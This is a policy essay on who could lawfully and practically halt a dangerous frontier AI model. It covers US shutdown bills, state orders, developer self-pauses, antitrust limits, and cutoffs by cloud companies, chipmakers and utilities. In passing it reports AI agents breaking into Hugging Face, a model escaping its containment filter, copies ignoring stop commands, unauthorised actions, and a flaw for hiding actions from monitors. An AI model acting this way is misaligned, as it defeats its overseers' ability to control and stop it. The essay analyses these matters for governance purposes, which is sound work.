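The bill also covers only companies that make "such technology" available to third parties. Broadband Breakfast cites a report that OpenAI had not released the model involved in the break-in. A laboratory may use its most capable model for internal research for months before giving any customer access. If "technology" refers to that particular model, the secretary could not order the laboratory to shut it down during that time.

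The revenue test creates a further gap because it requires the company and its affiliates to have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test excludes every new model. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the secretary could not have acted against it until 2027, and then only if it had earned at least $500 million in 2026. A court might avoid this result by treating all of a company's models as one technology, but the bill defines the technology as a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, which suggests a single system.

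The secretary could close some of these gaps because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technologies every year. The bill does not give the secretary the same power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could change the exclusion for tests.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these problems. It expressly covers development and internal use, has no revenue test for emergency orders, and applies to any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't exclude tests. However, the secretary would have to show that the Hugging Face agents posed a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That might be possible with 700 agents attacking a company that many others depend on, but the secretary would have to do it before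 anyone knew what the agents were doing.

The bill also extends an order to anyone who knows about it and acts with the developer in the forbidden activity. At 02:00, the order could bind the American cloud company once the government had notified the company. The order would be harder to enforce against a cloud company in country C.

### Could a US state stop a model worldwide?

Governor Newsom's expert panel published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. According to CalMatters, the report recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

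As described, the power is a backstop for when a company refuses to act. At 02:00 the developer is willing to stop its model but cannot, so a statute would need to cover inability as well as refusal.

A California order could easily have worldwide effects. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and a court with authority over a company can order it to act elsewhere. Even if the state did not ask for a worldwide halt, a company that could not reliably identify Californians might switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

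Whether such an order would be lawful is much less certain. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred limits on state laws that interfere with that commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though almost all of the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to strike down a law merely because it had effects elsewhere. But that ban regulated sales in California, whereas an order to stop servers in Texas from answering customers in France would directly regulate conduct outside the state. A California ban on a company offering the model to Californians would be easier to defend in court, but it would do little about copies that were out of control.

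Federal law could also override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, and the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive binds only federal officials. California could therefore lose its proposed rules on auditors and incident reports but keep its kill switch. A court might still find a conflict, especially if the commerce secretary had examined the same model and decided to leave it running.

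Trahan's revision would replace this with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lieu also says he would reject a federal standard that acted as a ceiling. A floor is harder to apply to halts than to audits, where stricter usually means more protective, because a state that orders halts on weaker evidence misses fewer necessary ones but orders more unnecessary ones.

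The technology industry wants one national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA, the industry's trade group, warned that a Connecticut law would create a "fragmented regulatory environment". Fragmentation is a serious concern for shutdowns because the unilateralist's curse would apply to the states. If each of the fifty states independently had a 1% chance of wrongly halting a particular model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In reality, few states could easily enforce an order against a frontier developer, and the others might not try.

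The best argument for state authority is that when a president refuses to act, a governor may be the only official both willing and legally able to order a halt. The president could not cancel the state's law alone. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force has to win in court. State orders could expire after a few days unless a federal judge confirmed them, which would give states a short emergency power but not the final decision.

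### Experts and the people who appoint them

Some people would prefer an expert agency to make the decision without politicians. Specialists can read the developer's logs, notice when an explanation makes no sense, and learn from one emergency to the next. Their expertise can also reduce both false halts and missed halts, which requiring more approvals cannot do.

Expertise may not be enough to make a regulator act quickly, as an example from aviation shows. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft while the US regulator still said it had no basis to do so. It changed its position on 13 March, and President Trump made the announcement. The agency had a respectable reason to wait, because it wanted data linking the two crashes, but it had also certified the aircraft. An agency that had approved an AI model might be similarly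 slow to conclude that the model was dangerous.

Engineers can estimate the chance that copies of an AI are escaping, but their expertise gives them no special claim to decide how much disruption a society should accept to stop them, such as whether hospitals should lose a service. This favours letting experts declare the emergency and an accountable politician choose the measure, at least when the shutdown would affect many people.

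Neither American bill separates the roles that way. The Kill Switch Act has the secretary act through CISA, which has technical staff, but the secretary still makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and must consult that person, but does not need their agreement. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving the under secretary many duties while establishing the position only in its list of definitions.

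The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verification organisation, which must tell the secretary if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would not have to act on the warning. The developer would also be paying the organisation that may have to report its model. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's panel suggested that the state might assign evaluations to auditors itself.

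One objection to both American bills is that naming a cabinet secretary may in practice give the decision to the president. Secretaries serve at the president's pleasure, so a president can press one to order a halt, or dismiss one who wants a halt the president opposes. CISA's director can be dismissed in the same way. In November 2020 Trump fired the agency's first director, Christopher Krebs, by tweet after Krebs contradicted his claims about election fraud.

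Naming a secretary still makes some difference, because a dismissal is public and the replacement has to sign a determination that a court can later examine. The FRONTIER Act also requires evidence of catastrophic risk, so a president's wish to punish a company is not enough. These restraints help prevent unwarranted halts, but they do almost nothing to ensure that a necessary halt is ordered, because both bills say that the secretary "may" issue an order and neither lets anyone require one.

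Congress could give the power to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. But the Supreme Court has been narrowing that kind of protection since 2020, and a commission may be hard to assemble in the middle of the night. A more modest change would require the secretary to answer every expert warning within a day and give reasons for refusing to act. The president would still control the outcome, but could no longer avoid a decision by saying nothing.

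### The critics' case

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use the Kill Switch Act quickly enough to solve a real emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he predicts that officials would be far more likely to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems. He is probably right about speed when a company wants to stop its own model, since it can act before the government finishes consulting. The power matters more when the company refuses, or is unsure and wants to keep earning money while it investigates.

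The government could misuse a shutdown law, but it can already misuse other laws, including the export rules it used in June. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace some of that improvised power with a procedure. Thierer's objection applies more strongly to the Kill Switch Act, which adds a new power and leaves the old ones in place.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum requirements and stop competing to do better. That could happen, but it is an odd objection to requiring companies to be able to switch off their own products, because developers that already have a reliable off switch would lose little and those without one are not usefully competing on safety.

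His free-speech objection is harder to answer. Campaigners raised it in 2010 against a proposed emergency "internet kill switch", which lawmakers abandoned partly because it might have threatened speech and created a single point of failure. A model produces text that people read, so an order aimed at that text could resemble censorship. An order to stop a model from attacking computers is easier to defend because it concerns conduct. The bills' definitions also mostly concern conduct, although "assistance" with a weapon may consist entirely of words.

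The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to how the government used its power in June and wants Congress to define that power. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado calls for written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines, an appeal and remedies short of a shutdown. She points out that Mythos returned in June for only about 100 vetted American institutions, which suggests a narrower restriction was possible from the start. The FRONTIER Act meets most of these demands. The Kill Switch Act allows narrower measures and an appeal, but it does not require that the company receive written reasons or notice before an order.

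Maldonado would also require the government to show that a dangerous capability is not already available from open-weight models, which anyone can download, or from foreign ones. American officials cannot recall either kind, so a halt might push users towards them. This test is sensible when the worry is what people might do with a model, as it was with Fable, but it makes no sense when copies of a model are escaping their developer's control, because a similar model in China does not make those copies less dangerous.

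Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping one company's model may not be enough. The program that connects a model to its tools may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can run almost anywhere. If the model goes offline, he says, the program can switch to another company's and carry on. Both American bills have this weakness because each order addresses one developer. The objection is weaker if the danger comes from the model itself, since a replacement may not have the same aims or may refuse to continue. But an official who wanted to be sure of stopping the program might have to send orders to several developers at once, without evidence that most of their models had done anything wrong.

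The chief executive of Hugging Face did not fully endorse the Homeland Security power. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* describes him as ambivalent about giving federal officials too much authority.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry out that decision. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly, and that if private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to maintain an off switch, but it gives the secretary no other way to stop a model if that switch fails.

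## Developers deciding to halt their own systems

A developer can switch off its own model without a special law. It controls the weights and the user accounts, and its engineers already take instructions from its managers, so they do not have to authenticate a message from an unfamiliar ministry. In the 02:00 case, the developer is also the first to know that something is wrong. It could therefore act faster than any official, if someone in the company has the authority to halt the model and is willing to use it.

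### Who inside a company can stop a model

The companies' published frameworks deal mostly with releases. At OpenAI, staff write reports on a new model's dangerous capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and advises the company's leadership, as AiNews explained when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, a board committee on safety and security can also block a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

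The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026 required both the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" to approve the release of a model that might have crossed a danger threshold, so either could block it. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in early 2025, the plan for such a model goes to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

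Blocking a release is much easier than stopping a system that people are using, because the company can take weeks to decide while the model is not yet in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects this difference. It firmly rules out deploying a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels, but for incidents it says only that response teams investigate and, "if necessary", act to contain them. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further on running systems. If the company could not adequately protect a released model, it would replace it with a less capable one. It also promised to rehearse emergencies that required restricting access.

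OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most specific rule for staff on duty. Automated detectors watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

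This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and as described it does not require anyone to contact the chief executive. It is still slow by software standards. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an hour could pass before anything stops. The rule covered training and testing, plus any tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Staff might hesitate to apply it to a product with millions of users, because each false alarm would cut off every user.

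A board committee is unlikely to meet within an hour, so it matters more for decisions that take days. Even then, it may have less power than it appears to. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. Directors who tried to halt a profitable model over the chief executive's objections might meet similar resistance.

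### What developers stopped in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also kept many tasks involving its Astra model paused until they met stricter security requirements, because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according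 to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's announcement uses "we" throughout and names no person or committee that made the decision. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters on it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and Altman defended it in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, or whether anyone had recommended it earlier and been overruled.

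The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Less capable models, and work without tools, could presumably continue. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. If so, even a developer willing to stop its own model cannot rely on being able to. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

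OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision blocked a release, so no customer lost a model they were already using.

Anthropic also paused some of its work after disclosing three incidents of unauthorised action by its models in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September. Axios, too, attributes the decision to the company rather than to a named official.

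Anthropic had sounded more confident in August, when it maintained in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It may have meant only a pause on that scale, but a reader would hardly have guessed that Anthropic had suspended some of its own training. Outsiders learned of the suspension only when the company chose to disclose it.

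These cases show that developers will halt their own work without an order, sometimes at considerable expense. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. But all of these halts affected training, testing or unreleased models, and none took away a product that customers were paying for. The closest precedent for that may be from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it because users could be given the previous version.

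### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Under a related clause in OpenAI's framework, quoted by AiNews, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

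The case for such conditions is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. This is a serious argument about pausing development, but every developer can make it, and in a close race none may ever lead by enough to trigger a pause. It is also a poor reason to leave a malfunctioning model running. For example, if thousands of copies are ignoring commands, stopping them reduces the danger whatever rivals do.

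Anthropic's pauses after July show that a company may stop without having pledged to. The pledge would have mattered if managers had a strong commercial reason to continue and employees or directors needed a commitment to hold them to.

### Requiring a switch but leaving it with the company

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch. Anews reports that the developer would be responsible for activating it, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government that responsibility.

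On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee first study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

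Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Before Kennedy's attempt, senators in both parties expected no movement on AI legislation, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Paul's objection is mainly about definitions, and a precise threshold for "advanced" models would answer much of it. The bill's larger weakness is that a company could comply by building a switch that works and never using it. The switch is still worth requiring, because an official's order to shut down a system would be useless if the company couldn't carry it out. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, pointed out that no law guarantees that companies have this ability. Kennedy's requirement would therefore help even if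 Congress later gave the shutdown decision to someone else.

President Trump chose a looser form of self-policing. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports to a board committee could tell directors about problems that managers would rather hide. The directors would still need the power to stop a running system, and the willingness to do so even if it is the company's main source of income.

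### Do developers know best and act fastest?

Supporters of developer authority argue that a company understands its own model better than any official does, can reach it sooner, and can stop it without giving the state power over private systems.

Developers are usually better placed than officials to explain a model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded its Mythos 5 model had engaged in "motivated reasoning" because it kept believing it was in a simulation after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. An official without the model's records could not have worked that out.

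Developers have been much worse at noticing trouble. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Other parties should therefore be able to raise an alarm too, even though the developer may be the best judge of it.

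How quickly a developer can halt its own system depends on preparation as well as access. A developer with a tested switch and a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit will almost certainly act before a government does. Companies that run AI agents built on other firms' models may be less ready. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.

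The worry about state power is stronger after the June order against Anthropic, which looked arbitrary and may have been unlawful. A company that halts its own model cannot use that power to punish a competitor or a critic of the government. But its decision also affects its customers. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt their work overnight. Smaller firms are especially vulnerable because they often rely on a single model. Customers did not elect the company's chief executive, and their contracts may give them the only way to challenge the decision.

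### Lost revenue and the limits of one company

Even a well-informed developer has a reason to wait, since it bears only part of the harm from a missed halt. In the earlier example, a missed halt does society twenty times as much harm as a false one, so the threshold for halting is about 5%. Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the harm from a missed halt and half of the harm from a false one. It would then lose 0.5 units by wrongly stopping for every 2 units it would lose by wrongly continuing, so its own threshold would be 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20%. If the probability that a halt is needed lies between 5% and 20%, a developer that considered only its own interests would keep running a model that society would want stopped.

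The shares are invented, but they illustrate a remedy that doesn't require an official to decide. If the law made the developer pay half the loss from a missed halt, the developer's threshold for halting would fall back to about 5%. This would work less well for a catastrophe so large that the developer could not pay.

Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. He may well mean it, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list on the stock market, and shareholders will then be able to see what each halt costs.

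A developer can stop only its own models. It cannot stop a rival's model with the same flaw or a stolen copy of its own weights. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. Developer authority is well suited to halting one model early, but a society-wide halt would require every developer to make the same decision.

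### Could competitors lawfully halt together?

After Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower development, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A formal agreement between them to slow down would raise a problem under competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less.

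In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to stop selling their models because competition among them was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

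European law is at least as awkward, since the EU treaties' ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to a halt would be trying to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced it. The developers could ask for an exemption on that ground, but would have to show that consumers benefited and that the agreement went no further than necessary.

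Whether a halt by several developers breaks antitrust law depends largely on what they agree to. If one developer warns the others of a dangerous flaw and each decides for itself to suspend its model, there is probably no unlawful agreement, even if they all stop on the same night. A short joint suspension to fix one specific flaw would be riskier but defensible. An agreement not to release better models until everyone is ready looks much more like a cartel. Prosecutors might decline to bring a case over an emergency halt, but in the United States customers who lost service could still sue for three times their losses.

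Companies have more freedom to ask for government action together than to agree among themselves to halt. American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government, so the laboratories' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urges governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI development, carries little antitrust risk. A government order for each company to halt would also make an agreement among them unnecessary.

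Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act might allow developers to arrange a joint halt in advance. It lets the president or a delegate approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike most of the act, this section has no expiry date. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Officials would have to find that conditions might threaten national defence, consult the antitrust authorities and approve the plan. This would take far too long during an emergency, but officials could approve a plan beforehand and let the developers decide when to activate it. An administration that opposed slowing AI could still refuse to approve one, which would leave the companies to decide separately.

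## Cloud providers, chipmakers and utilities

If a developer cannot or will not stop its own model, another company may be able to, because many models run on computers that other companies own, power or connect to the internet. Such a company is a de facto holder, meaning a party able to stop AI systems whether or not any law gives it the right.

A company may be able to stop an AI system without having a contract that permits it or a legal duty to do so. A cloud company can usually cut off a customer, and its contract lets it, but no AI law in Perez's survey requires it to. An electricity utility can disconnect a data centre, but is generally allowed to do so only for reasons such as unpaid bills or a danger to the network. A chipmaker can do almost nothing to a chip it has already sold.

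Even a contract that gives a company broad rights doesn't give it the authority to issue a halt order. A cloud company that suspends a customer is withdrawing its own service, not ordering anyone to act, though people who relied on the model may not notice the difference.

### Who can cut what

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assign at least one "intervention owner" to each level of an AI system, from hardware to software. Most owners have both precise and blunt options. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

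The table applies this scheme. The times are rough estimates, and they start when the owner decides to act.

| Intervention owner | What it can cut | How precisely | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An account, a feature or a whole model | Very | Seconds or minutes, with a tested switch | Services built on the model |
| Firm running the agent program | An agent's tools and permissions | Very | Minutes | The agent's legitimate work |
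| Cloud company | An account, a group of servers or their internet access | Fairly; it may not know what each server is doing | Minutes | Other services on the same servers or account |
| Internet carrier | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Poorly, if services share an address | Minutes to hours | Other services at those addresses; the computers keep running |
| Data-centre operator | A rack, a room or the building | Poorly, unless it knows which machines matter | Minutes to hours | Other tenants |
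| Chipmaker | New chips, spare parts and software updates | Customer by customer | Months or longer | Other projects that need the chips |
| Electricity utility | The building's grid supply | Poorly | Minutes to cut the supply; hours or days for backup fuel to run out | Other tenants, perhaps neighbours |

Shutdowns by the owners of physical equipment tend to cause more collateral damage, but they depend less on the AI's own software working. In the 02:00 case, the copies ignore the developer's stop commands, but they would still lose network access if the equipment's owner disconnected them.

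Cloud companies' tools can stop AI agents more precisely if customers prepare. In *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that customers should give each agent's workload its own identity on the cloud platform. The customer can then revoke one agent's access and leave the others working. Without separate identities, someone may have to either stop more than necessary or stop nothing.

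### Cloud companies and their contracts

Google, Meta and xAI run many of their frontier models in their own data centres. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes nearly all of today's AI systems as hosted in third-party data centres, which is an overstatement for frontier models. Still, a few companies dominate the market for rented computing. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, though that figure covers all cloud computing and is only a rough guide to AI.

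A single cloud company probably could not halt OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon in addition to its arrangement with Microsoft, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one provider switched off its share, the others might take over some of the work.

Standard cloud contracts give providers broad freedom to suspend customers. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party. Google Cloud's terms also allow emergency suspensions, but only to the minimum extent and for the shortest time needed. A model attacking other companies' computers would easily justify suspension under either contract. But a frontier developer that spends billions has probably negotiated its own contract, and outsiders rarely see those.

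### When cloud companies have cut customers off

Amazon took about a day to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, Amazon's trust and safety team told Parler it would suspend the site's hosting over posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued Amazon.

Amazon could end Parler's contract immediately, even though the contract seemed to promise 30 days' notice. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Amazon could do this whenever it already had the right to suspend a customer, and that Parler's breach gave it that right. Levy, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, says the contract's restrictions covered any content that "may be harmful to others" or was "otherwise objectionable".

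On 21 January the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to make Amazon restore Parler's service. By then Parler had a minimal site running through a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*. The judge also found it too speculative to claim that Amazon, which did not yet host Twitter, had acted to help it. A developer that suspected its cloud company of favouring a rival might find it just as hard to get a quick remedy.

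On 22 July 2025 Microsoft blocked the email and Teams accounts of staff at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft held 49%. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara four days earlier. Nayara said Microsoft had given no notice and had acted on its own reading of European sanctions, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the accounts by 30 July. Microsoft did not say publicly who had made the decision.

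Microsoft acted much more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the calls out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first story.

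So cloud companies will cut off customers without a court order, and quickly if they think the matter is urgent. These cases are weaker evidence of what would happen with a dangerous model, because the company might not know about the danger. Anyone could read Parler's posts, but Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what Unit 8200 was doing. A cloud company that promises not to look at its customers' data may know that a developer is using thousands of servers but not why.

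A customer that is cut off may also just move to another provider. Moving a frontier model would be harder than moving a website, since few companies have thousands of spare processors, but someone could copy the model's weights before the cut-off.

### Chips after the sale

A chipmaker can refuse a customer new chips, spare parts, updates and technical support, but chips that are already running don't need any of these to keep running overnight.

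The industry has much more power over future chips. O'Keefe says that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes 90% of advanced chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build the machines needed to make the most advanced ones (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*). These companies could slow the growth of AI over months or years, but they could not affect the copies running at 02:00.

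Some researchers have proposed building an off switch into AI chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, rejected the idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers" and that the same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way in and turned out to have serious flaws. Castro (2024) had already warned in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that foreign and American users would worry that the US government could shut down their computers.

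The security objection is serious, because anyone who stole the codes could disable scanners and data centres together. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese officials had summoned it days earlier over suspected back doors in one of its chips. Its objection applies mainly to a switch that the chip's owner doesn't control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that authorities could place directly at data centres. A switch that only the data centre could operate would add little to the power it already has over its machines.

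Nvidia has since accepted closer tracking of its chips. In December 2025 it introduced optional monitoring software and repeated in the announcement that its processors had no kill switches. According to TechSpot, the software can show where a chip is operating but cannot disable it. A year later Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

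The Chip Security Act would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). By December, congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

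The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling, and it would not give anyone an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that the law may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Lieu and Obernolte, who each sponsor a federal bill on AI shutdowns, co-sponsor the act. Their own bills work through the developer, so they can support an off switch for models without wanting one in every chip. Better records of where chips are would still help officials find the buildings that a shutdown had to cover.

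### Cutting the power

Texas has made it easier to disconnect very large data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, prepares for "firm load shed", an emergency in which the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect some customers to keep the rest running.

According to *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, by the law firm Butler Snow, the law applies to non-critical customers that connected after 31 December 2025 and take power at transmission voltage, the high voltage used on long-distance lines. That would include most new data centres built for frontier AI, but not older ones. Pillsbury, another law firm, says utilities must develop procedures for curtailing these customers' power and install any equipment they need to do it.

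In an emergency, the order would start with ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid and tells each utility how many megawatts to shed. The utility consults the data centre if it can, so that the operators can shut machines down in a sensible sequence. If they do not reduce their demand, the utility can cut the supply.

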